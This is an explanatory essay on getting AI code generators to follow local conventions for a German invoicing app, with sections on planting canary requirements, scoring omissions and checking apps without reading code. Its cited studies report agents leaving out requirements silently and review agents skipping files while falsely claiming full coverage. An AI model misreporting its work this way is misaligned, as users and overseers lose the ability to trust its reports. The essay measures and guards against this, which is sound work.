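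A model may leave out a requirement that it obviously knows about if the specification doesn't state it. *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs that look up internet addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. An attacker can try to send such a program a forged answer. One defence is to mix capital and small letters at random in each question and reject any answer that doesn't repeat the same pattern. When 14 models were asked which security checks such a program needs, 13 mentioned this defence. Each model then wrote the program three times from a specification that did not ask for the defence, and all 42 programs lacked it.

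The researchers then added one paragraph asking for the missing defence. Of the 38 new programs they could judge, 13 were still vulnerable to the attack. A different weakness affected 24% of the programs both before and after, so the paragraph worked because it named the defence, not because it made the models more careful in general. The experiment did not test local conventions, but a model can likewise describe a German date format correctly and still leave it out.

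Two of the 14 models, Kimi-2.6 and MiniMax-2.5, omitted the defence every time, even after the specification asked for it.

Naming a standard can get an AI to include safeguards that the user didn't list, but it may still leave some out. The SOC 2 study, *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, tested the effect of adding a sentence that said the data was sensitive and the program had to meet SOC 2, without naming any particular safeguard. The code contained 47% to 88% of the expected safeguards without that sentence and 86% to 100% with it. For the two original models, the average gain was 46 percentage points for a program that receives uploaded files, but only 4 for the login service. None of the login services included a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, so a user who wanted one would have had to ask for it by name.

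These figures come from one program per combination of model, task and wording, and all the models were Anthropic's. The study comes from Vanta, which sells compliance tools. None of its tasks involved local conventions, but the result raises the question of whether a phrase such as "follow German conventions" would be enough to get the right date format, decimal commas and paper size.

*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) examined a similar problem in translation between English and German. Five small models, which can run on an ordinary computer, translated sentences containing dates, times and numbers, and a script checked whether each value was correct and in the right format. Average accuracy was 50.3% when the prompt named only the language and 49.8% when it also named the country. When the prompt spelled out the rules, for example that German uses a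 comma before decimals, accuracy was 53.3% without the country and 53.8% with it. The improvement over plain translation met Kaye's threshold for statistical significance only when the prompt also named the country.

The SOC 2 sentence may have helped so much more because the models in that experiment were far stronger. Naming the country may also add little to a request for a German translation, which already suggests Germany. Neither experiment shows what happens when a strong model builds an app for German users. Naming the country is worth doing because it takes only a few words, but the request should also list each convention that would cause real trouble if the model got it wrong.

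### Writing down the conventions

An owner can find most local conventions by going through them category by category. For each one, the owner writes down the rule, an example of what goes in and an example of what should come out. For the German invoicing app, the list might look like this:

| Category | Rule | Example input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | German everywhere, including error messages and emails | Save an invoice without a customer | "Bitte wählen Sie einen Kunden aus." |
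| Numbers | Period between thousands, comma before decimals, also when typing | Type 1.234 as a quantity | The app records one thousand two hundred and thirty-four |
| Currency | Two decimals, with the euro sign after the amount | A price of one thousand two hundred and thirty-four and a half euros | 1.234,50 € |
| Dates | Day, month, year | 4 March 2026 | 04.03.2026 |
| Time zone | Berlin time, including summer time | Create an invoice in Berlin at 00:30 on 1 July 2026 | 01.07.2026, although it is still 30 June in London |
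| Tax | Each product has its own rate, 19% or 7% | Books for 1.000,00 € | 70,00 € VAT |
| Sorting | Ä sorts with A | Customers named Bauer, Zander and Äpfelhof | Äpfelhof, Bauer, Zander |
| Paper | A4 | Print an invoice | A page of 210 × 297 mm |
| Export | Semicolons between columns, decimal commas, correct umlauts | Export an invoice to Müller for 1.234,50 € | A German copy of Excel shows "Müller" and the amount in separate columns |

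Such a list is useful even if the model has detailed information about Germany, because a country can have more than one accepted convention. Kaye notes that German business writing typically follows a standard called DIN 5008, which accepts dates in year, month, day order as well as the more familiar DD.MM.YYYY. An app that printed 2026-03-04 would follow an accepted convention, but not the one this owner wanted.

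The original request for the invoicing app said only that dates appear as DD.MM.YYYY. A fuller version could read:

> Show every date as DD.MM.YYYY on the invoice, in the invoice list, in the search box, in emails and in exported files. For example, an invoice issued on 4 March 2026 shows the issue date 04.03.2026 and the due date 18.03.2026. A search for 04.03.2026 finds invoices from 4 March, not from 3 April.

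This version names each place where a date appears, so that a generator can't satisfy it by fixing only the invoice. It also rules out the most likely wrong default. The 4th of April would be a poor example date, because 04.04.2026 looks the same whether the day or the month comes first.

The request also said that the app handles VAT at 19% and at 7%. It could say instead:

> Each product has its own VAT rate, either 19% or 7%. One invoice can contain both rates. Show the tax for each rate on a separate line. If a product has no rate, stop and ask for one; never assume 19%. For example, a chair for 200,00 € at 19% and books for 1.000,00 € at 7% give 38,00 € and 70,00 € VAT and a total of 1.308,00 €.

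An app that applies a single rate of 19% would give a total of 1.428,00 €, so the example exposes the omission that the owner missed. The instruction to stop also prevents the app from silently using a default when a rate is missing.

There is little evidence that examples make a generator more likely to follow a requirement. Li, Huang and colleagues added a worked example to a DNS rule that the specification already stated, and had four Claude models write the program again. The attack succeeded against 2 of 12 programs both before and after the change. With so few programs, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

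Onagh and Nayebi found that specifications with acceptance criteria, which describe a situation and the result that should follow, were associated with worse programs. This may not be evidence against using examples, because the light template had a heading for acceptance criteria and the longer one, as printed, did not. The difference between the two groups could explain the whole association.

An example is useful mainly because the owner can check the program against it. Someone who cannot read code can still enter a chair and some books and compare the total with 1.308,00 €.

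The list should also stay short, because more demands can make software less reliable. Dente and colleagues found this when they restricted how agents could build a server, although they tested technical demands, not local ones. An owner who works in only one time zone and never exports data can leave out the rows on time zones and exports. It makes sense to put most of the detail into requirements whose failure would cost money or break the law.

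### Asking the generator for its assumptions

The owner can also use the generator to find gaps in the list. Before any coding starts, the request can end with an instruction such as this:

> Before you write any code, list everything you would have to assume about language, numbers, currency, dates, time zone, tax, sorting, printing and export. For each assumption, show an example of what I would see on the screen. Then wait for my answers.

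The DNS experiment suggests why this could work. Nearly all the models could name the missing defence when asked, and most programs included it once the specification asked for it. If the owner gets the generator to name a convention and then adds it to the request, the app is more likely to follow it. However, Li, Huang and colleagues did not test this whole sequence. The models named the defence and wrote the programs in separate sessions, so it is unclear whether a list in the same conversation would be enough by itself. It is safer to turn each confirmed assumption into a written requirement.

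*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask good questions, using 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance website Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. Another model plays the client and has the complete requirements. The agent chooses when to stop asking, then builds the software without further help. It passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

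For two weaker models, the researchers also measured how the result depended on what the agent knew:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking helped a great deal, but complete requirements helped much more. Some of the gain from asking would probably not occur in the invoicing example, because the agents also had to learn technical details from the client, such as how someone would start the program and what form its output should take. Without these details, software could fail the tests even if it did what the client's business needed.

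The agents also stopped asking too early. On average, they obtained full information on only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on which of the nine models they used. These averages exclude unusually short or long conversations. The agents could ask any number of questions and were told to clarify anything that affected their work, so the study did not measure how often agents ask without being told to. The researchers also did not score local conventions separately.

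The timing of the questions mattered too. When the two weaker models could keep asking questions while they coded, their pass rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as the code and the conversation grew. If this holds more widely, an owner should settle the list of assumptions before the generator starts building.

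An agent can misunderstand a requirement even after the client has explained it clearly. When the researchers later asked the agent about requirements that the client had fully explained, it answered incorrectly for between 2.8% and 6.4% of them, depending on the model. An owner can catch some of these misunderstandings by asking the generator to restate each requirement with a new example, such as the tax on an invoice with three products.

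### Requirements that users do not know they have

A serious objection to this is that users cannot state what they don't know they are assuming. The German owner never thought to mention that Ä comes near the beginning of the alphabet, because they had never seen a customer list that put it after Z. The *SWE-Clar* results may be too optimistic here, because the simulated client had the complete requirements. A real client might answer a question about sorting with "the normal way", or agree to a technical assumption without understanding it.

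People can often recognise a requirement that they would not have thought of. An owner who sees the word "sorting" next to three customer names can say which order is right. The templates in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment named only general kinds of rules, such as boundary conditions or behaviour to avoid, but programs written with the longer template failed far fewer tests. They still failed a third of the tests, so the template did not uncover every requirement, and the participants had training that most owners lack.

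Old documents can also reveal assumptions. An invoice from last year shows the date format, the decimal comma, the tax lines and where the tax number goes, including details its author no longer notices. The owner can give the generator a copy with the customer's details removed and ask it to list every convention it finds. An invoice doesn't show how the customer list should sort or what happens at midnight, so the owner still needs the checklist for such things.

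Users also don't each have to write their own text. Dhuri's text was the same for all 50 tasks and referred to none of them, yet it removed most of the faults the checks looked for. A trade association or a firm of tax advisers could write a similar text for small German businesses, and thousands of owners could paste it into their requests. An app-building website could add it automatically for customers in Germany. The text would cover shared conventions but not a particular firm's habits, such as a discount for customers who pay within a week.

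The objection is strongest for legal requirements. An owner may recognise the right date format at a glance, but will not notice that a tax identifier is missing without knowing that an invoice needs one. The generator may well be able to state the rule, so it is worth asking what German law requires on an invoice before the coding starts. But the owner cannot judge whether the answer is complete, and should have a tax adviser check the list before sending the first invoice.

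## Planting canary requirements and scoring the result

An owner with forty requirements can add a few canary requirements to the request and check those first. They can give an early sign of whether the code generator worked through the whole list, before the owner spends an afternoon checking all forty.

No published study appears to have planted language, currency or date-format canaries in requests to code generators and counted how many were implemented. The method described here combines older practices from outside AI with measurements from related research. Some evidence supports its parts, but nobody has tested the whole method.

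### Brown M&M's and planted bugs

In the 1980s the rock band Van Halen sent concert venues a 53-page list of demands that included a bowl of M&M's with no brown ones. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Van Halen Demand Concert Venues Remove Brown M&M’s*, the singer, David Lee Roth, wrote in 1997 that the clause was a test. The band brought nine trucks of equipment to venues used to three, and a floor too weak for the weight could be dangerous. If Roth found a brown M&M backstage, he concluded that nobody had read the contract closely and that the entire production needed checking.

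An ordinary bag of M&M's fails this test. A stage manager who sorted six bags before a Milwaukee concert in 1980 found more brown ones than any other colour, so if a bowl has none, someone must have taken them out.

The band Kansas used a gentler version of this test in 1985. It requested double-scoop tutti-frutti ice cream cones that it didn't need, and a venue passed by mentioning the request, even if it supplied no ice cream.

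Software testers in the 1970s used a method called error seeding to estimate how many bugs remained in a program. Someone added known bugs at random, and testers then looked for as many bugs as they could find. Suppose they found 16 of 20 planted bugs, along with 40 real ones. If they had also found about 80% of the real bugs, the program had about 50 in total and 10 remained. The programmer Gerald Weinberg described the practice in 1970 as a cure for overconfidence, borrowed from an air-defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert.

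Canaries rely on the same assumption as error seeding, although they measure the generator and error seeding measures the tester. The estimate of 10 remaining bugs is right only if the planted bugs were as hard to find as the real ones. Likewise, canaries give a fair estimate of omissions only if the generator is as likely to drop them as it is to drop the requirements the owner cares about.

### Choosing the canaries

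For the German invoicing app, the owner might choose these five:

| Canary | Quick check | Likely default |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice list has a separate column for the weekday | An invoice of 4 March 2026 shows "Mi" | No such column |
| The first invoice has the number 3001 | Create an invoice | 1 |
| The button that saves an invoice reads "Rechnung ablegen" | Look at the button | "Speichern" |
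| A discount of zero appears as a dash | Create an invoice without a discount | 0,00 € |
| The name of a downloaded invoice ends in the customer's postcode | Download the invoice | Only the invoice number |

The owner can check all five canaries with one trial invoice, without opening the code. If the generator drops one, no customer pays the wrong amount. The owner can also leave all five in permanently, which avoids the risk of causing a regression by removing them.

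The canaries should be spread through the request, each next to the requirements it resembles. Roth put the M&M's clause in the middle of the technical demands. If all five canaries were at the top, a generator could omit requirements from the second half of the request and still implement all five.

Canary requirements should also go against the generator's habits. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the canary method. It tested 12 models on 60 programming tasks and judged, one by one, whether the agents followed 256 different rules. To find out what agents do by default, it also ran tasks on nine models without the rule in question. If at least five of the nine behaved alike, it labelled the rule as matching the default, opposing it or neither. Where this evidence was missing, it used other labels, some of them assigned by hand.

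All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed the default. On average they followed 78% of all rules but 72% of the opposing ones, which implies about 84% for the rest. A test made up of rules that agree with the default would therefore overstate how well a generator follows rules. The lowest rate, 54.5%, was for opposing rules in the user's own request, which is where an owner would put a canary. But Huang and colleagues chose tasks partly for how well they separated good models from weak ones, so this rate doesn't predict how a generator would do on five small requests about an invoice.

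*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a much sharper contrast. Models broke two kinds of rule that went against their habits 10.5% and 8.1% of the time, and other rules at most 0.4% of the time. The researchers attributed 36 of the 47 failures to habit, but all 36 came from two web-design tasks, so the contrast may reflect web-page styling more than habits in general.

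One of those two tasks also contained a contradiction. It required a styling method that needs a second file, but it also required the whole program to be in one file. The owner could make the same mistake by asking for every date to appear as DD.MM.YYYY and then asking for the weekday in front of every date. Putting the weekday in a separate column avoids the conflict.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a good way to catch such mistakes in advance. The researchers hid defects in collections of files to see whether AI reviewers would report them. Before the experiment, they confirmed that a model found each defect when it saw only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing once they removed the defect. Similarly, a user can test a canary by requesting a tiny app with that canary alone. If the generator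 can't build the canary even then, its absence from the full app doesn't show that the generator lost track of the request.

### Learning the default rate

Whoever runs the test should also generate the app a few times without the canaries. A weekday column will probably never appear unless someone asks for it, but a request in German may produce the German date format anyway.

Suppose the generator uses DD.MM.YYYY in 6 of 10 apps when the request doesn't mention dates, and in 9 of 10 when it does. The second figure looks like 90% obedience, but some of those nine apps would have had German dates in any case. Let *h* be the chance that the generator acts on the instruction, and assume that it otherwise falls back on its usual behaviour. If *b* is the rate without the instruction and *a* the rate with it, then

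*a* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*b*, and so *h* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Here *h* is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 75%. With ten apps in each group, this estimate is very rough. It also becomes unstable as *b* approaches 1, because the instruction could make a difference in almost none of the apps. Real local conventions can serve as canaries, but arbitrary canaries such as invoice number 3001 need fewer trial runs.

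### Repeating the request

A single app reveals little about the generator, because the same request can produce different software each time. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) covered 560 combinations of a possible security weakness and a particular setup, with three identical attempts at each. In 123 of them (22%), the attempts differed in whether the code was secure.

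Huang and colleagues ran every task three times. For the same model and task, the share of rules followed differed by an average of 15.6 percentage points between the best and worst rounds. That is more than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. If someone tries two generators once each and one keeps more canaries, the difference may well be due to chance.

Each repetition should start in a new session, with the same wording and, as far as the user can control it, the same model. Ten repetitions are a lot to expect from an owner who wants one invoicing app. An app-building website, a consumer organisation or an IT adviser with many small clients could run them far more easily. The owner can still use the canaries as a warning, because if one is missing, the rest of the list needs checking at once.

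### Scoring each canary

The tester uses the app first, then reads the generator's closing message, and gives each canary one of four scores. For the weekday column they would be:

| Score | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Built | Every invoice in the list shows the right German weekday |
| Partly built | The column exists but shows "Wed", or stays empty for some invoices |
| Left out with notice | There is no column, and the generator tells the user so |
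| Left out without notice | There is no column, and the generator doesn't mention it or claims that it exists |

A comment inside the code does not count as notice. A general remark that the app may need further adjustments does not count either, because it would be true of any app.

Sometimes one fault makes several canaries impossible to check. If the app has no invoice list, it can't have a weekday column either. Scoring every canary that depended on the list as a failure would count one omission many times, so Huang and colleagues kept one failure and treated the dependent rules as not applicable. The missing list matters more to the owner than the missing details.

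An automated search of the code can report success for a requirement that the program doesn't meet. A script that checks the currency by looking for "€" would pass code where the sign appears only in a comment, in a label that never reaches the screen, or in front of an American-style amount such as €1,234.50.

The search can also miss the euro sign in an app that displays it correctly. Many programs contain only the currency code EUR and a setting for German conventions, and the browser adds the sign when it displays the amount. Others write the sign as a numeric code. The tester should therefore check the screen by creating an invoice for 1234.50 euros and looking for 1.234,50 €.

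AI judges avoid this problem, but their verdicts can be unreliable. In *Harness-IF*, a language model was involved in about 87% of the verdicts. In an earlier check of a similar setup, it agreed with human reference labels 69% of the time. When a different model replaced the judge, the two agreed on only 62% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. Those rules were often hard to judge, whereas a user can easily see whether a button reads "Rechnung ablegen". This is a strong argument for choosing canaries that users can check by looking.

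### Fidelity, silent omission and disclosure

Let *N* be the number of canaries scored, counting each canary once per run. Of these, *B* are built, *P* partly built, *D* left out with notice and *S* left out without notice. Three rates follow:

- Fidelity = *B* / *N*
- Silent omission rate = *S* / *N*
- Disclosure rate = *D* / (*D* + *S*)

Partly built canaries count in *N* but not in *B*, so they lower fidelity. The tester should report their number separately, because a column that shows weekdays in English is a different kind of fault from a missing column.

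Suppose a tester plants the five canaries in 10 runs and gets these invented results, with none partly built:

| Canary | Built | Left out with notice | Left out without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday column | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| First number 3001 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Button label | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dash for no discount | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Postcode in file name | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 2 | 7 |

Fidelity is 41 out of 50, or 82%. The silent omission rate is 7 out of 50, or 14%. The generator disclosed 2 of its 9 omissions, a disclosure rate of 22%.

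Publishing only the 82% total, without the row for each canary, would hide how much the score depends on the choice of canaries. The dash accounts for seven of the nine omissions, and if the tester had replaced it with a canary that always survived, fidelity would have been 96%.

Two generators with the same fidelity can leave their users in very different positions if only one discloses its omissions. A generator that disclosed all nine omissions would have passed every time under the standard Kansas applied to its ice cream.

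Smyth and colleagues measured something close to a disclosure rate, but for reviewing files instead of building software. They had 12 models carry out five kinds of review, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into each model's working memory, so the job was feasible. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. By this lenient measure, the agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs.

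The agents admitted the gap in 152 of those 774 runs (19.6%), did not mention it in 213, and claimed to have reviewed everything in 409. The prompts had asked them to report how they scoped the review, so asking for disclosure was evidently not enough. The admission rate ranged from about 4% for GPT-5.6-luna to 41% for Claude Opus 5.

In its 61 incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed to have covered everything. Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in 54 reviews and made false claims in 8. A tester who recorded only silence would give Opus 5 a perfect score, so a false claim has to count as leaving out a canary without notice. Recording false claims separately may also be useful, since a user who reads one has less reason to check than a user who is told nothing.

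*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) uses "fidelity" for the reverse comparison, checking written requirements against existing code. Each probe is a question about what the program does, and the code supplies the reference answer. If the code gives a 15% discount and the document says 20%, the method treats the document as wrong and a model proposes a correction. That makes sense for an old program whose documentation is out of date. It would be harmful for a new app, because the model would respond to the missing 7% tax rate by proposing to edit the owner's request. Canary checks therefore always use the request as the reference.

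### How many canaries a tester needs

Suppose a generator drops each requirement with probability *q*, independently of the others. All *m* canaries then survive with probability (1 − *q*)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one goes missing and raises the alarm is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

If *q* is 10%, five canaries raise the alarm in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of runs. To reach 90%, the tester needs 22.

| Chance of dropping each requirement | 5 canaries | 10 canaries | 22 canaries |
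|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 68% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 90% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

A few canaries can expose a generator that omits requirements often, but they will usually miss one that omits them rarely. If a generator omits 2% of requirements, about a third of apps with 20 requirements will lack at least one, but five canaries will reveal an omission only about one time in ten.

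Twenty-two canaries would outnumber the six requirements in the owner's original request, and the experiments on "constraint decay" found that extra technical demands can make software work less well. The tester can instead spread the canaries over several runs, drawing a different five from a larger pool each time. Each app then has fewer extra demands to meet, and the result depends less on any one choice of canaries.

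Small samples also leave the omission rate very uncertain. If 3 of 12 canaries go missing, the best estimate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. The chance of losing three or more canaries at a true rate of 5% is about one in 40, as is the chance of losing three or fewer at 57%. Any rate in between is reasonably consistent with the result.

A perfect score is just as easy to overrate, because a generator that drops 45% of such requirements will still keep all five canaries about once in 20 runs.

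For the invented results above, the same method gives an interval of about 69% to 91% for fidelity and 6% to 27% for the silent omission rate. The interval for the disclosure rate is wider, from 3% to 60%, because that rate is based on only nine omissions. A generator with high fidelity omits few requirements, so a tester has few cases from which to estimate its disclosure rate.

### Why fifty checks are worth less than fifty

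These intervals assume that the 50 results are independent, which they are not. The five canaries in one run are tested in a single attempt at the app, so a generator that stops early or misses part of the request can omit several of them together. The ten runs also repeat the same request, so the generator faces the same difficulty each time, as the row for the dash shows.

Statisticians allow for the first problem by working out an effective sample size. With *m* canaries per run and a correlation of *ρ* between the results within a run, it is

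*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0, the 50 results count as 50 independent results. If it is 1, every run keeps or loses all five canaries together, so the results count as only 10. At 0.5, they count as about 17, and the interval for 82% fidelity widens to roughly 57% to 96%.

The second problem is harder because more repetitions do not solve it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* describes an exploratory 2026 experiment in which agents had to end certain messages with a status tag. The experiment repeated four scenarios 20 times each on six model services. In one case the tag was absent all 77 times. In another, the outcome depended entirely on the scenario, with the same result in all 19 attempts at one scenario and the opposite result in all 59 attempts at the others. The omissions looked random only in a third pattern.

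A tester who ran only the single scenario, however many times, would have been completely wrong about the others. Ten runs of the invoicing request mainly show how the generator handles that request, so a tester who wants to judge the generator in general should plant canaries in requests for several kinds of app.

### Copying long lists of numbers

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark much like a canary test. The researchers gave 11 models a list of long decimal numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code containing all of them. A script then searched the generated code for each number as an exact string of characters.

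The request had two versions. One asked only for a variable for each number, and the other also asked for the program to add the numbers up. Each model received each version 100 times at each list length (100, 300 and 500 numbers). With 100 numbers, 44% of the runs copied the whole list in the first version and 39% in the second. With 300 or 500 numbers, none did.

A program with missing numbers can still run and print a sum. Similarly, when an owner pastes in a list of 300 product prices, the app will look finished even if it contains only 280 of them.

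The results also show that real omissions can be far from independent. With 100 numbers, DeepSeek-R1 copied an average of 97.4%. If each number had an independent 97.4% chance of being copied, about 7% of its runs would be complete, since 0.974¹⁰⁰ is about 0.07, but 94.5% were. Nearly all the missing numbers came from a few bad runs, which omitted almost half the list on average. Llama 3.3 70B came much closer to the formula, which predicts that 72% of its runs would be complete, and 66.5% were.

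Performance on short lists was a poor guide to performance on long ones. Llama 3.2 3B copied 99.7% of the numbers when there were 100, but 11.3% when there were 300 and 1% when there were 500. The best model, gpt-oss 120B, fell from 100% to 74% and then 36%. Haque and colleagues conclude that the chance of copying each number falls as the list grows. If that chance were fixed, the average share copied would be the same at every length.

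An owner should plant canaries in the full request. If all five survive in a small sample app, that is weak evidence that they would survive in an app with forty requirements.

The causes of the collapse are less clear. More than half of the runs with 500 numbers contained none of them, and the best run had only 271. The researchers suspect that some models reached their output length limit, but they did not analyse the raw text and could not confirm it. If they are right, those runs don't show that the models lost their place in the list. All 11 were open models that the researchers ran themselves, and they were far weaker than today's best, so the lengths at which they failed are out of date.

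Searching for exact strings works better for this benchmark than for a currency format, because the benchmark requires the code to contain certain characters. But the search would count a number in a comment as present and a correct number in a different notation as missing. The researchers suggest keeping long lists in a separate file that the program loads, which is better than any canary for the price list because the model never has to copy it.

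### From canaries to the requirements that matter

The owner cares about the postcode in the file name only as a canary, because its presence or absence might indicate whether the AI also implemented the 7% tax rate. This inference is the weakest part of the method.

Roth was confident about the equivalent step, and wrote that a brown M&M meant you were "guaranteed" to find a technical error. Smithsonian magazine doubts the whole explanation and thinks the clause was mostly publicity. It cites the music writer Chris Dale, who pointed out that the person making the band's sandwiches is not the electrician. Finding a brown M&M is therefore weak evidence that the wiring is faulty, and finding none is even weaker evidence that it is sound.

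This objection can apply even when a user gives the whole job to one code generator, because many coding agents can hand parts of a job to other agents. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to do so in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. If one agent writes the screens and another the tax calculation, perfect button labels are little evidence that the tax is right. Some canaries should therefore be close to the calculations that matter, like the dash for a zero discount.

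Even a single agent may implement easy requirements and omit hard ones. A good canary is small, isolated and quick to check, and models in *MTAC-IFBench* almost always met constraints of that kind. A rule such as charging the right VAT on a mixed invoice depends on the product list, the invoice form, the totals and the printed page, so the canary score will tend to overstate how reliably the agent implements such rules.

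Choosing canaries that go against the generator's habits has the opposite effect. A generator might well use "Speichern" despite the canary and still get both tax rates right, because invoicing software with two rates is common. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In *Harness-IF*, the same rules tended to be hard for different models, and each model's pass rates correlated with the whole group's at 0.80 on average. The score therefore depends heavily on which rules a tester picks, so it is safer to use it for comparing generators on the same list than for estimating how many real requirements are missing.

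This example shows how much the canaries could reveal at best, if they were perfectly representative. Suppose the generator drops 2% of requirements in half of all runs and 20% in the other half. Before any test, the chance that the 7% tax rate is missing is 11%. All five canaries survive in 90% of runs in the first group and 33% of runs in the second. If the owner finds all five, the run is probably from the first group, and the chance that the tax rate is missing falls to about 7%. If at least one canary is absent, that chance rises to about 18%.

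The canaries change the odds by a factor of about two and a half, which helps users decide how much else to check. They cannot replace a trial invoice for a book, which takes a minute and shows directly whether the app charges 7%.

Smyth and colleagues provide the best available evidence that one visible failing goes with others. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. But the agents that made false claims had skipped files, which presumably contained some of the defects. The result shows that incomplete reviews miss more defects, but it doesn't show that a trivial omission predicts a serious one.

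Researchers could test the prediction by generating a hundred invoicing apps from one request, scoring the canaries and the real requirements separately, and checking whether the apps missing more canaries were also missing more of the real requirements. If the two kinds of omission were unrelated, canaries would be of little use to someone with a single app, although they could still help compare generators.

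A canary can also stop working once it becomes well known. By August 1980 newspapers were joking about Van Halen's M&M's, and venues gave interviews about sorting them. Once the clause was famous, a bowl with no brown M&M's no longer showed that anyone had read the other 52 pages. A published set of canaries could fail in the same way if it entered the training data of later models, or if a company tuned its generator to pass. The generator would then build the weekday column every time without being any more reliable with tax rates.

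Testers can guard against this by inventing new canaries for each test and keeping them private until it is over. The canaries should also look like the ordinary preferences of a slightly fussy client. An odd request, such as a duck-shaped invoice number, would be easy to check, but a model might recognise it as a test.

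## Checking the finished software without reading its code

Most people who check AI-written software run it and see whether it seems to work. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming training. All three groups tended to say that they check this way and that AI-written code is useful but prone to hidden errors. The groups differed in how often they check the code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always do, and the only people who said they never do had no programming training. These answers are self-reported, but *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 practitioner sources, also found that skipped testing and uncritical trust were widespread.

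Running an app exposes crashes and buttons that do nothing, but finding a missing requirement this way depends on how good people are at noticing that something isn't there.

### How well people notice omissions

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, researchers showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of the same sales data from an invented TV company. None had worked in programming or data science, but all regularly used marketing data to make decisions. An AI model had written and run the code for each analysis. The participants saw only a description of the method and the results in ordinary language, which the researchers had corrected where it didn't match the code. The researchers asked them to list the shortcomings of each analysis, including any missing steps. Every analysis had at least one shortcoming.

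The conditions favoured careful checking. A highlighted note with each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Even so, the group did not consistently detect any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this, since most of these marketing professionals didn't object when an analysis of the causes of sudden sales peaks left out holidays.

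The participants caught wrong steps more often than missing ones. In one task, the AI had to add new variables that might help predict sales, and nobody named a variable that it should have added but hadn't.

The researchers then surveyed 18 new people, breaking each description into clearly separated steps. One task was to find out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed this simple flaw, compared with 8 of 9 who saw only the separate steps. But when each step also listed two alternative methods, only 4 of 9 noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. With groups this small, the differences between formats are only suggestive.

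The model, Llama 3.1 70B, is old, but that matters little because the experiment tested the readers. A more important limit is that the readers read about an analysis and could not try anything out. Some asked for concrete results, such as a chart of the forecast, instead of error statistics. The owner of an invoicing app can get a concrete result at any time by making an invoice.

### Apps that run and give wrong answers

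Flaws can be as hard to see in a working app as in a written description. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied small apps that answer what-if questions, such as how sales would change if a firm spent more on advertising. They gave three models 150 questions each, and for every question the model had to write an app with sliders, a chart and a live prediction.

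Some failures were obvious because the model produced no working app. This happened in 17.3% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.7% by GPT-5 and 44.7% by GPT-4o. Silent failures were more common. Depending on the model, between 35.5% and 81.9% of the working apps got at least one part of the question wrong. When a question stated a goal, such as maximising sales, up to 77.5% of a model's apps had the wrong goal or none. When it set limits, up to 58.2% misrepresented or dropped them.

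Even if the model with the fewest visible failures also had the lowest silent rate, it would have handled only 0.827 × 0.645, or about 53%, of its questions correctly, and the other two models must have done worse.

One question was how much two kinds of online advertising had to increase for a division's sales to pass $950,000, considering only weeks with fewer than 15,000 views of a third kind. GPT-5's app had sliders and a coloured chart, and it clearly reported that the target was out of reach and the best possible result was $933,027. But Gathani and colleagues' system found increases that reached the target, with predicted sales of $1,253,612. GPT-5's code had based its predictions on all of the division's weeks, not just those specified in the question, and had searched through increases that barely changed the result. A manager using this app would have given up on the target, and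 nothing on the screen would have suggested a mistake.

All three models are now old, and they had to write each app in one pass, whereas current coding agents can run and revise their work. Two people who wrote down what each question meant disagreed at first about 44.2% of them, so some of the "wrong" apps may reflect another reasonable reading. Today's rates are probably lower, but a newer model that made the same mistake could produce an equally convincing screen.

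One research system first translates the question into a short list of named items, such as the goal, the limits and the part of the data to use. A person can compare this list with the question before any app exists. At first, 52.4% of the lists were correct, and of the 578 wrong ones, 520 would still have produced a working app. Repairs aimed at specific items raised the share of correct lists to 80.4%.

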